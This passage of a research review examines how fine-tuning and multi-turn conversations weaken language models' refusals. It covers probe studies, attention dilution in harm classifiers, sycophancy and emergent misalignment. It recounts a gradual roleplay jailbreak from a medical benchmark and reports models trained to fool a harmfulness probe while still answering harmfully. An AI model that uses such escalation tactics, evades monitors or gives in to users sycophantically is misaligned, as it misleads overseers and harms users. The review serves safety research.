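They then tested an intervention called split-softmax. If the system prompt's share of attention is π, the method raises it to $\pi^k$, with *k* between 0 and 1, and scales down the remaining attention so that the total stays at 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. For a given loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as repeating the system prompt during the conversation did. Repetition worked better in later turns and split-softmax in earlier ones. The result shows that extra attention to an instruction helps, but it could help whatever had caused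 the model to stray.

Later studies have confirmed that models lose track of instructions as conversations get longer, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises several of them. But *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departure from a reference behaviour levelled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Salmani and Lewis found a similar pattern in safety, with most of the decline in the first six replies.

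### When attention explains behaviour

Attention weights can be a poor guide to what information a model is using. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. Trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token or on punctuation, even though these carry little content. Information from the system prompt can also reach a late token indirectly, through tokens in between that have already incorporated it. Attention disorder, Huo and Johnson's measure of how widely attention spreads, has the same limitation because it uses only the weights.

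Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, avoids the problem by measuring the trace a prompt leaves in the residual stream. Xiang ran a model on two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, and measured how far apart the internal states were after *t* tokens of that text. The distance shrank roughly as

$$\delta(t)\propto t^{-\alpha}$$

In the deeper layers of small trained models, the decay exponent α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. With α = 0.65, the difference shrinks to about 22% of its original size when the text becomes ten times as long.

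Xiang then tested whether the prompt's shrinking share of attention was responsible. To offset this shrinkage in Pythia-160m, a base model with 160 million parameters, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the length of the text. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to a later stretch of text as long as the prompt.

| Boost | α, prompt boosted | α, later text boosted | Rise in prediction error, prompt / later text |
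|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 | none |
| Half strength | 0.48 | 0.63 | 2.6% / 1.3% |
| Full strength | 0.25 | 0.53 | 16.1% / 10.3% |

Prediction error here means perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. At half strength, boosting the prompt slowed the forgetting considerably, while boosting the later text hardly slowed it. This is good evidence that the trace fades because attention is diluted. However, the raw attention weights predicted the rate of fading only briefly, early in training. By the end of training, most of the attention weight was on the first token and the punctuation.

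The effect on behaviour is less certain. Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write a story over eight turns while the user wrote in English. All the replies were in French in 78% of conversations without a boost, and in 84% to 91% with one. Each condition had 32 conversations, so the difference is two to four conversations, which Xiang describes as a trend. In a separate test with long single replies, the boost made the model much more likely to start talking about the instruction itself.

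Xiang's experiments also suggest why an instruction can keep affecting a model's output after the model pays less attention to it. When a model wrote freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the model's text after 512 tokens, although most other details of the prompt had become undetectable. The model's first words were in that language, and they influenced each later word. An early refusal or safety lapse might persist in the same way, by shaping later replies, but nobody has tested this.

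The clearest link between attention and a safety decision comes from classifiers that screen text for harm. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid a short harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 such classifiers. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful cases they caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. When the researchers instead repeated the harmful passage to fill the same length, the share fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from diluting the harmful passage rather than from length.

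In the six classifiers examined internally, attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and the preference for the answer "unsafe" weakened along with it. The two remained correlated after controlling for length. Multiplying attention to the harmful passage by eight in the 5% of attention heads that most consistently picked it out raised the detection rate by 6.4 percentage points, while the same increase in randomly chosen heads did not raise it.

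Attention explains a small part of this failure, because changing it changes the classifier's decision and an equal change elsewhere does not. Showing the classifier only the harmful passage raised detection by 22 points, more than three times the gain from changing attention. The test also used long documents rather than conversations, and the task was to classify text rather than decide on a reply. There is no comparable test for a chat model that becomes less safe over several turns, so a fall in attention to its safety instructions is only a hint of the cause.

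Chen and colleagues' results also affect how to count safe turns, because such studies often use classifiers of this kind as judges. Llama Guard 4 caught 55.5% of harmful cases at about 250 words and 9.1% at about 4,000. Salmani and Lewis used it to label replies in conversations of up to 51 turns. If they gave it the whole history with each reply, it may have missed many unsafe replies late in the conversation, and the real decline would be steeper than they reported. Judging each reply with only the context needed would reduce this problem.

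Fine-tuning can change where a model directs its attention. Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers with the models they were fine-tuned from, and found that largely the same attention heads picked out harmful text in both, but that fine-tuning had made those heads more selective. It is not known whether training on conversations also changes how fast a chat model forgets its instructions. Xiang measured this rate only in models without such training, and names the effect of training as an open question.

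## Comparing internal signals before and after a model is changed

Fine-tuning can shift directions inside a model, so lower readings from a harmfulness probe after fine-tuning are hard to interpret. The model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may now represent the same distinction along a different direction.

### Frozen probes, refitted probes and causal tests

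A frozen probe keeps the weights and threshold it learned on the original model, while a refitted probe learns new ones from the changed model's activations on the same labelled prompts.

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions. In the original model, harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones (4, 0), and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that uses only the first coordinate and flags anything above 2 misses 2% of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning then rotates the representation by 60°, which moves the harmful average to (2, 3.46). The two groups are as far apart as before, but the harmful average is now exactly at the frozen probe's threshold, so the probe misses half of the harmful requests. A refitted probe uses the new direction, (0.5, 0.87), and works as well as the original did before fine-tuning.

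| State of the model | Harmful average | Separation, frozen probe | Separation, refitted probe | Harmful requests the frozen probe misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2% |
| Rotated by 60° | (2, 3.46) | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Groups closer together | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Separation here is the gap between the two groups' average readings, divided by the standard deviation within a group. Only the refitted probe distinguishes a rotation from a real loss of separation, because the frozen probe gives the same result for both.

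In this example, a frozen probe keeps a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 87% for 30° and 50% for 60°. Probes can keep more than this in real models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found rotations of 30° to 35° in models trained to imitate another model's outputs, yet the base models' probes kept 88% to 98% of their strength. An angle can overstate the change because two probes give nearly the same readings if they differ only along directions in which the activations barely vary.

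A frozen probe can also wrongly suggest that a model is safe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained to lower a frozen probe's harmfulness score learned to do so while still giving harmful answers. A refitted probe may rely on information that the original one ignored, so its success shows only that the activations still contain some way to separate the groups.

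Researchers need a causal test to show that the model uses the information either probe detects. They add or remove the direction in both versions of the model and compare the effect on the replies.

### Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. To find out what changes inside the model when this happens, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) applied frozen probes to 138 fine-tuned models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA to fine-tune eight instruct models, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, on five ordinary datasets, three times per dataset. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on three of the datasets. In 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

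For each original model, the researchers trained linear probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on 288 more of each. They read the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins.

Read at the end of the request, the frozen probes kept 97% to 113% of their original separation in all 138 versions, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Read just before the reply, they kept a median of 87% of that separation in the versions that still refused, but only 38% in those with weakened refusals. At the original threshold, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened versions and never flagged a harmless one. The signals for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, which had not moved.

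Refitting the probes raised the retained separation from 38% to 67%, so part of the apparent loss came from a change in how the model represents the information, and part was a real narrowing of the gap. Fine-tuning also disturbs this position in general. A frozen probe for whether the request was long, an unrelated property, kept 72% of its separation in versions where refusals held and 58% in versions where they weakened. But the harmfulness reading followed refusals much more closely, with a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise in compliance across the 138 versions.

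The pattern also holds for individual requests. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1, the harmful requests that weakened models complied with had a median of 0.95 at the end of the request. Just before the reply, their median was 0.39, compared with 0.62 for the harmful requests the models refused.

These results suggest that the fine-tuned models still detect harmful requests but refuse them less often. The reading just before the reply seems to reflect the model's tendency to refuse more than the harmfulness of the request. In the original models, it flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look dangerous, while the reading at the end of the request flagged 1% to 6%. If the fine-tuned models do still detect harm, a repair would have to restore the link between detection and refusal, and teaching the models again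 what is harmful might do little.

It may be too strong to say that the weakened versions still "recognise" harmful requests. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and their harmful and harmless requests came largely from different collections, which made them easy to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the frozen probes kept a median of 84% of their separation in the weakened versions at the end of the request and 46% just before the reply. Separation still held up better at the end of the request, but recognition no longer looks fully intact.

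The researchers also took readings during 40 of the LoRA runs. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals, the separation just before the reply had fallen to 50% after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 45%. Compliance had risen by only 9 percentage points by then, compared with 22 at the end. Some lag is expected because these models always chose the most probable token, so a refusal turned into compliance only when a compliant opening became more probable than a refusing one. The lag was measured over training steps, so it doesn't show that the reading would fall several turns before the first unsafe reply in a conversation.

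All the requests in this study were single prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that earlier turns led their probes to classify a harmful reply as harmless, so conversations may affect recognition of harm in a way that fine-tuning does not. A fine-tuned model could then stay safe for fewer turns because of both the fine-tuning and the conversation. Researchers could test this by taking both of Cao's measurements at each turn.

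### Predicting which models are fragile

Developers would like to know how easily a model's refusals will weaken before they fine-tune it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, propose a score that needs only an instruct model and its base model. At each layer, they look for a direction along which the instruct model's activations vary a lot and the base model's vary little, on the same 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. They measure the separation $d_\ell$ between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction, and its cosine $c_\ell$ with the refusal direction. For a model with *L* layers, the Geometric Fragility Score is

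$$\text{GFS}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\bigl(1-|c_\ell|\bigr)$$

A layer adds most to the score when it is late in the network and separates the prompts well along a direction that has little to do with refusal. For example, layer 24 of 32, with a separation of 2 and a cosine of 0.25 with the refusal direction, adds 0.75 × 2 × (1 − 0.25), or about 1.1. The 16 published scores range from 0.16 to 2.33, which seems low for a sum over dozens of layers, so Lee and colleagues may have averaged the layers instead.

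They tested the score by fine-tuning seven models with LoRA on up to 200 harmless examples and then sending each 50 harmful requests as single prompts. Two of the seven had complied with many such requests from the start. That leaves five:

| Model | Score | Compliance before | After 5 examples | After 10 examples | After 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
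| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 68% |

Gemma had the lowest score of the five models and was the only one below full compliance after 200 examples, but a score with no predictive value would put Gemma last one time in five. The other four models tied at 100%, so the result doesn't show whether the score ranks them correctly. Gemma also complied with every request after 10 to 150 examples, and its three runs with 200 examples ranged from 48% to 80%. The highest-scoring model, Tulu, was the first to fail, which is some evidence for the score.

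Lee and colleagues also tested causation by removing one direction at a time from six models while they generated replies. In four of the models, removing at least one of three candidate directions clearly reduced refusals. But removing the direction used in the score clearly reduced them in only one model, Mistral-7B-v0.2, where refusals fell from 31% to 9%. This result weakly supports treating the score as a measure of how a model refuses.

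Compliance rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B complied with all 50 requests after five harmless examples in this study, but with only 34% to 59% of requests after 1,600 examples from the same dataset in Cao's study.

### Scoring training examples by how they move the weights

Researchers can also track the loss of safety in a model's weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get a danger direction. They obtained a safety direction the same way, using preference training on safety data. Moving a model's weights along the danger direction made it steadily less safe, and moving them along the safety direction made it safer.

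The researchers then fine-tuned three instruct models on ordinary instructions. The weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. In Qwen3-8B, most of this movement came before most of the drop in safety. The weights moved about 6 units along the danger direction while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4, then moved more slowly as the score dropped below 1. This matches the order Cao and colleagues found with activations, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined more evenly on one of the two datasets.

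The danger direction may partly measure the general effects of supervised fine-tuning, since any two rounds of it might move the weights in similar ways. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning both to make the danger direction and to train on the ordinary instructions, whereas the safety direction came from DPO. Comparing the danger direction with one from a harmless fine-tune that left safety intact would help rule out this explanation.

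To score a single training example *z*, the researchers calculate how one training step on it would change each weight matrix, $\Delta W_m(z)$, and compare this change with the two directions:

$$\text{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m\left\langle\frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert\Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, and each $\hat V$ has length 1. Dividing by the length of the change prevents inflated scores for examples with short answers.

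To test the scores, Wang and colleagues sorted training examples into five groups of 1,000, from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group. For Qwen3-8B and the Dolly dataset, the copies gave harmful answers to 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% of test questions. The rate fell with each safer group in 10 of 12 settings. A simpler method, which used a reward model to rate the safety of each example's text, produced this consistent decline in one of six settings. It separated the riskiest and safest groups nearly as well, with an average gap of 43.8 points between their rates, compared with 49.9 for the original scores.

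These tests again used single prompts. The score could miss a training example that keeps first replies safe but makes later ones less safe, because it wasn't designed to detect failures that appear after several turns. Researchers could try building a danger direction from conversations that start safely and later become unsafe.

### Signals that alignment training changes

Another difficulty in comparing a base model with its instruct version is that the base model may not show the behaviour at all. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five pairs of models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. They were looking for the direction in a model's representations that separates cases where it gave in to the cue from cases where it kept its right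 answer. Four of the five base models almost never gave in, which left too few cases to compare.

The researchers therefore labeled each prompt by whether the instruct model had given in to the misleading cue or resisted it. They then ran the base model on the same prompts and tested whether its activations separated the two groups. Since the instruct model might simply give in on harder questions, they repeated the test without the cue and subtracted that result from the first.

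The AUROC measures separation as the chance that a random case from one group scores higher than one from the other, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the four base models, the cue added only 0.01 to 0.09. In the instruct models, the directions scored 0.20 to 0.31 higher than random ones. Subtracting them from the activations restored the right answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where the model had given in, compared with under 5% for random directions.

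The base and instruct directions had an average cosine of only 0.04 to 0.10, so a frozen probe from the base model would be nearly useless in the instruct model. This may not reflect an extreme rotation, because the signal in the base models was weak, and a weak signal gives a poorly defined direction that would produce a low cosine anyway. In one model, OLMo-2, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. At that stage, the share of right answers it abandoned rose from 5.3% to 57.7%, and the direction already had a cosine of 0.83 with the final model's. Gupta and colleagues asked for one-letter answers to single prompts and left out the cue that involved a longer dialogue.

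Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five lineages, from base models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to release. After the model answered a question, the user replied in a second turn, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their right answers, while later versions gave them up more often, starting with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo-2.

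The number of answers a model changes depends on two quantities that can be measured separately. The gap is how strongly the model favors its own answer over a suggested one, measured in log-odds, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1 and a push of 1.5, so it switches. Its instruct version has a gap of 4 and a push of 3, so it keeps its answer even though the suggestion moved it twice as far.

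Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large. Similarly, a fine-tuned model might start with a stronger preference for refusing, and so be safer at first, but lose more of that preference with each user message. Yao and colleagues didn't test this. They measured the model's output probabilities, not its internal activations, and their conversations ended after two turns.

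*No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how an internal signal's causal effect differs between base and instruct models. It identifies a direction in two base models associated with writing to someone in particular rather than continuing a text. Adding this direction to Gemma-2-9B's activations made the base model agree with a user's wrong answers 2.5 percentage points more often, and the instruct model 36.4 points more often. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of agreement barely changed in either version, but the instruct model's output probabilities shifted towards agreeing. On questions of moral judgment, the effect was larger in both instruct models than in their base models. The same direction can therefore have a much stronger effect after training, and a probe that only detects whether a signal is present would miss the difference.

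Sun and colleagues disagree with Yao's team about how firmly base models hold to their answers. Using the same objection, they found that two base models gave up 48% and 58% of their correct answers, compared with 72% and 75% for the instruct versions. Both teams found that post-training makes models give in more often, but the size of the increase evidently depends on how researchers prompt the base model.

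Sun's team also steered the instruct models in SYCON-Bench's five-turn debates. Gemma's average Turn of Flip was 3.18 without steering. It fell to 2.39 when they strengthened the model's internal signal for addressing someone and rose to 3.76 when they steered the other way. For Llama, the figures were 2.77, 2.17 and 3.46. An internal signal can therefore affect how many turns a model keeps its position, at least for sycophancy. The base models have no matching result because they can't sustain a debate.

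### What a comparison over several turns needs

To learn whether fine-tuning makes a safety signal fall sooner in a conversation, researchers should first run the original and fine-tuned models on the same transcripts. If each model writes its own replies, a difference in the signal may come from the different text rather than the changed weights. In a second run, researchers can let each model write its own replies and check whether the signal predicts its failures.

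Researchers could measure the model's internal signals at every turn, both at the end of the user's message and at the last template token. Frozen and refitted probes would both need training on conversations of varying length, since otherwise their outputs may reflect conversation length. No conversation should appear in both the training and the test data. A control probe for an unrelated property, such as request length, would show how much of any decline is specific to harm.

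Average readings over the conversations that are still safe can mislead, because those conversations are probably the easier ones. A better test is whether a low reading at one turn raises the hazard at the next. Researchers can check this with the discrete-time hazard model by adding the reading to $X_i$, next to the language model's version, and letting it change from turn to turn. If low readings predicted failure in both versions and the readings fell faster in the fine-tuned one, that could explain a lower safe-turn count. Researchers could test this explanation by steering the signal back up at a chosen turn and checking whether the first unsafe reply comes later than when they steer along a random direction with the same strength.

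They would also need several training runs for each dataset. In Cao's study, runs that differed only in random seed ended with compliance rates up to 26 percentage points apart. With differences that large, a researcher who compared only one pair of models could see an effect of the training data where there is none.

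## Fine-tuning for ordinary tasks and special fields

Most people who fine-tune a chat model have a harmless purpose, such as better answers to medical questions or more fluent Portuguese. Researchers have known since 2023 that such training can weaken a model's refusals, but nearly all the evidence comes from tests of single requests. A medical benchmark comes closest to a before-and-after test over several turns, because it happens to include two open models and versions of them trained further on medical data.

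### Two medical models and their originals

In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese. They had language models write requests that violate 67 ethical guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, and kept those that at least two of five other models refused. An attacking model then turned each request into a conversation that led up to it gradually, using one of seven strategies, such as posing as a researcher or a novelist. Two judge models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged the two scores.

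In one conversation, the user was ultimately seeking a way to make uninsured foreign patients pay in advance and to withhold treatment until they did. The user first asked, as a graduate student, how American hospitals dealt with unpaid bills in the early 20th century. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer scored 10. The user then asked for realistic dialogue for a drama set in 1920s New York, and the score fell to 6. Finally, the user asked for the "operations manual" that the drama's hospital director hands to the staff. The model wrote a manual that forbade treatment without prepayment, and this answer scored 1.

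Across all models, the median score was 9.5 at the first turn, 6.0 at the second and 5.0 at the third. (In an earlier version of the study, with 22 models, the last two medians were 6.5 and 5.5.) As the example shows, this drop isn't purely a loss of safety. The first message is harmless by design and the third isn't, so some models might fail the third even if it came first.

Comparing models on the same conversations avoids this problem. Qwen3-8B had an overall safety score of 5.60, and its medical fine-tune, II-Medical-8B, scored 4.50. Qwen3-32B scored 6.40, and its medical fine-tune scored 4.85. Larger models were safer in every family that Liu and colleagues tested at several sizes, yet the 32-billion-parameter medical model scored lower than the original Qwen3-8B.

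It's unclear whether the medical models started lower or declined faster, because the paper plots each model's scores by turn but doesn't print the numbers. If the overall score is the average of the three turns, a gap of 1.10 could mean that II-Medical-8B scored 1.10 lower on every turn, or that the two models were level on the first turn and 1.65 apart on both later ones. A steeper decline seems more likely, because the first message contains nothing for a model to refuse. The paper also describes the medical models' scores as falling sharply in later turns, and both II-Medical models were below 4.0 by the third.

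 The paper also describes the medical models' scores as falling sharply in later turns, and both II-Medical models were below 4.0 by the third.

Liu and colleagues count a score of 2 or less as a complete failure. By that standard, only about 15% of one II-Medical model's conversations and 17% of the other's stayed safe for all three turns. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the share was about 8% for both models, roughly half as high. Showing how fine-tuning changed the survival curve would require comparing the fine-tuned models with the original models at each turn.

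The scores also measure more than safety, because a reply must anticipate further harms and propose detailed solutions to earn a 9 or 10. A model that had become worse at Japanese or at reasoning could therefore lose points without complying with harmful requests more often. II-Medical-8B answered only 39% of questions on the Japanese medical licensing exam correctly. Both pairs also come from one original family and one developer, with a single training run each. The pairs are good evidence that medical fine-tuning can make a model less safe over a conversation, but weak evidence of how often it does.

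### Harmless data and single requests

The single-turn research began with Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions. Both models then gave harmful answers more often, although the data contained nothing harmful. Later studies found the same effect after training on school mathematics.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how repeatable such results are. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with LoRA on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, repeating each combination with five random seeds. They sent every version 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, but by varying amounts. After four passes through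 Dolly, two Llama versions that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. The paper calls the original models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions, which would have had less safety training to lose.

Cao and colleagues found an even wider spread between seeds, so training II-Medical again on the same data might have produced a noticeably safer or less safe model.

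The language of the training data also matters. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small instruct models on each of the nine versions. They tested each fine-tuned model in English and in the language of its training data.

| Model | Compliance with unsafe requests after fine-tuning |
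|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Rose sharply for every training language except Irish, and often doubled |
| Gemma-3-4B | Hardly moved after English training; rose fourfold in Portuguese after Portuguese training |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rose in English for all nine training languages, but in only about half of the tests in the training language |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Fell for every training language except Chinese |

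The fall for Qwen3-0.6B may not be an improvement. The model also complied with fewer harmless requests, which Hawkins and colleagues take as a possible sign that training had damaged it. A model that no longer gives useful answers will complete many safe turns. Changes in general ability didn't explain the rest of the pattern, since compliance rose with ability in some models and fell with it in others. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that automatic judges can also misjudge fine-tuned models in different ways depending on the language, so it is more certain that these changes vary than how large they are.

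Studies of medical fine-tuning disagree about individual models. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe answers rose by 59.6 percentage points in UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, and fell by 35.8 points in another, Aloe-Beta. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical became safer and Aloe less safe.

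The two studies tested different tasks and perhaps started from different versions of the models, which may also have affected the results. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* compared Aloe-Beta with a model it labels Llama-3.1-8B base, which gave unsafe answers 59.7% of the time. If that was the version without refusal training, almost any instruction training would have made it look safer. For someone fine-tuning a chat model, the fair comparison is with that chat model before fine-tuning. Aloe-Beta's training data also included medical safety examples, so its result doesn't show the effect of medical data alone.

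### Why refusals weaken

One explanation is forgetting. Neural networks often get worse at an old task when they learn a new one, because the new training changes weights that the old task relied on. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat refusing harmful requests as the old task and the user's data as the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the error on the user's data but does nothing to keep the error on the safety data low.

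They adapted several methods designed to prevent forgetting, and the most effective was dark experience replay. It stores a set $\mathcal{B}$ of unsafe prompts, together with the output scores *z* that the safe model gave each possible next token. During fine-tuning, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{user}}}\bigl[\text{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\bigl[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\bigr]$$

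The first term is the usual prediction error on the user's examples. The second penalises the model for moving away from its former output on the unsafe prompts, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Across three model families and three tasks (mathematics, sentiment classification and programming), this method kept attack success lower than ordinary fine-tuning without reducing task performance.

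Replay could help no matter what had weakened the refusals, so its success doesn't prove that forgetting was the cause. A control experiment by Fraser and colleagues gives better evidence. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the human-written or borrowed answers with the Llama model's own. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage, and one pass through the Dolly version made the model slightly safer. The training procedure was the same, so most of the harm must come from learning answers unlike those the model would have given. The model may lose the link between detecting harm and refusing, since Cao and colleagues' probes could still detect harmful requests in models that had begun to answer them.

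If fine-tuning weakens refusals through forgetting, the least practised ones should fade first. A model whose safety training contained few long conversations would have weaker refusals at turn 5 to begin with, and these might fade faster than its refusals at turn 1. A replay set of single prompts could then protect the first reply but leave later ones exposed.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* proposes a different cause, the similarity between the user's data and the original safety data. In the first experiment, the researchers sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by how Llama-2-7B-Chat represents each example, then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists. Its harmfulness rose from 0% to 56.3%. It rose to only 40.7% when they used an earlier method to pick the 100 harmless examples closest to known harmful ones. Examples that closely resemble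 one another apparently do more damage than examples that resemble harmful text.

The researchers then built their own chat models with safety data that was either similar or dissimilar to a later task. After the models were fine-tuned on that task, attacks succeeded up to 10.33 percentage points more often on those with similar safety data. The researchers suggest that refusals learned from a narrow range of examples break down when the model is later trained on similar examples.

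If this account is right, the damage depends on the format of the user's data. Fine-tuning on single questions and answers would mostly weaken refusals of single requests, while fine-tuning on long customer-service chats would weaken refusals more late in a conversation. A company's model could then pass a single-prompt safety test because its training data had a different format from the test.

A third explanation, from the 2024 paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by Qi, Panda and colleagues, is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Those tokens determine whether the model goes on to refuse, as it does after "I can't", or gives the harmful answer, as it does after "Sure, here is". Fine-tuning on direct, helpful answers makes compliant openings more likely, and a small shift in these probabilities is enough to change the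 whole reply.

Each turn starts a new reply, so a model that is less likely to open with a refusal would be more likely to fail at every turn. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the rate at which a model opens with a refusal from 99% to 95%. In a test of only the first reply, the difference would be four percentage points. But if the user asked ten times and the replies were independent, fine-tuning would lower the share of conversations that stay safe from about 90% to 60%.

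Measuring the hazard at each turn could help separate these explanations. A similar rise at every turn would favour the explanation based on first tokens, while a rise mostly in late turns would fit the loss of poorly practised refusals. If the pattern changed when researchers presented the same training material as conversations rather than single exchanges, that would support the similarity explanation.

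### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as advising users to electrocute themselves. They called this emergent misalignment. It could also happen without bad intentions, for example if a company trained a model on poor medical advice by mistake.

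Later experiments have reproduced the effect, but their results differ on how common it is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of unrelated prompts after training on medical, financial or sports data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found the effect in all four models it tested, including one pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early mostly avoided misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance.

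Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned how robust the effect is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice misaligned the model, as expected. About 40 safe examples then seemed to realign it, and more training on risky advice did not seem to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the realigned model. Earlier work had reported a sudden change in the LoRA weights that matched the change in behaviour, but the researchers could not find one that did so reliably.

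The title overstates the evidence. Rao and colleagues did produce emergent misalignment, and only the lasting cure disappeared. They also tested only one model on eight questions. Their result is still a reason for caution when comparing safe-turn counts, because a difference in the length of training answers can be mistaken for a difference in safety.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to put the measurements on a common footing with a benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on prompts outside the subject of the training data. If $r_b(M)$ is the rate of behaviour *b* in the original model and $r_b(M')$ the rate after fine-tuning, the shift is

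$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)}$$

A rise from 50% to 70%, for example, counts as a shift of 0.4, because it covers 20 of the 50 points left before 100%. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relationship with model size. Ministral's large shift may partly reflect lost ability, since its scores on capability tests also fell by nearly seven points. Qwen3.8's shift may be small because, in 48 of its 64 layers, the LoRA additions didn't reach the parts that mix information between tokens.

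The control runs are the most direct evidence on harmless fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same prompts with good answers, and the average shift in these copies was near zero. Training on good answers about a narrow subject therefore doesn't seem to cause broad misalignment. It also had little effect on the behaviours that a model should avoid by refusing, which suggests that the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning depends on the data and settings. EMERGE used one pass through the data and a low learning rate, whereas Fraser and colleagues made up to five passes at twice that rate.

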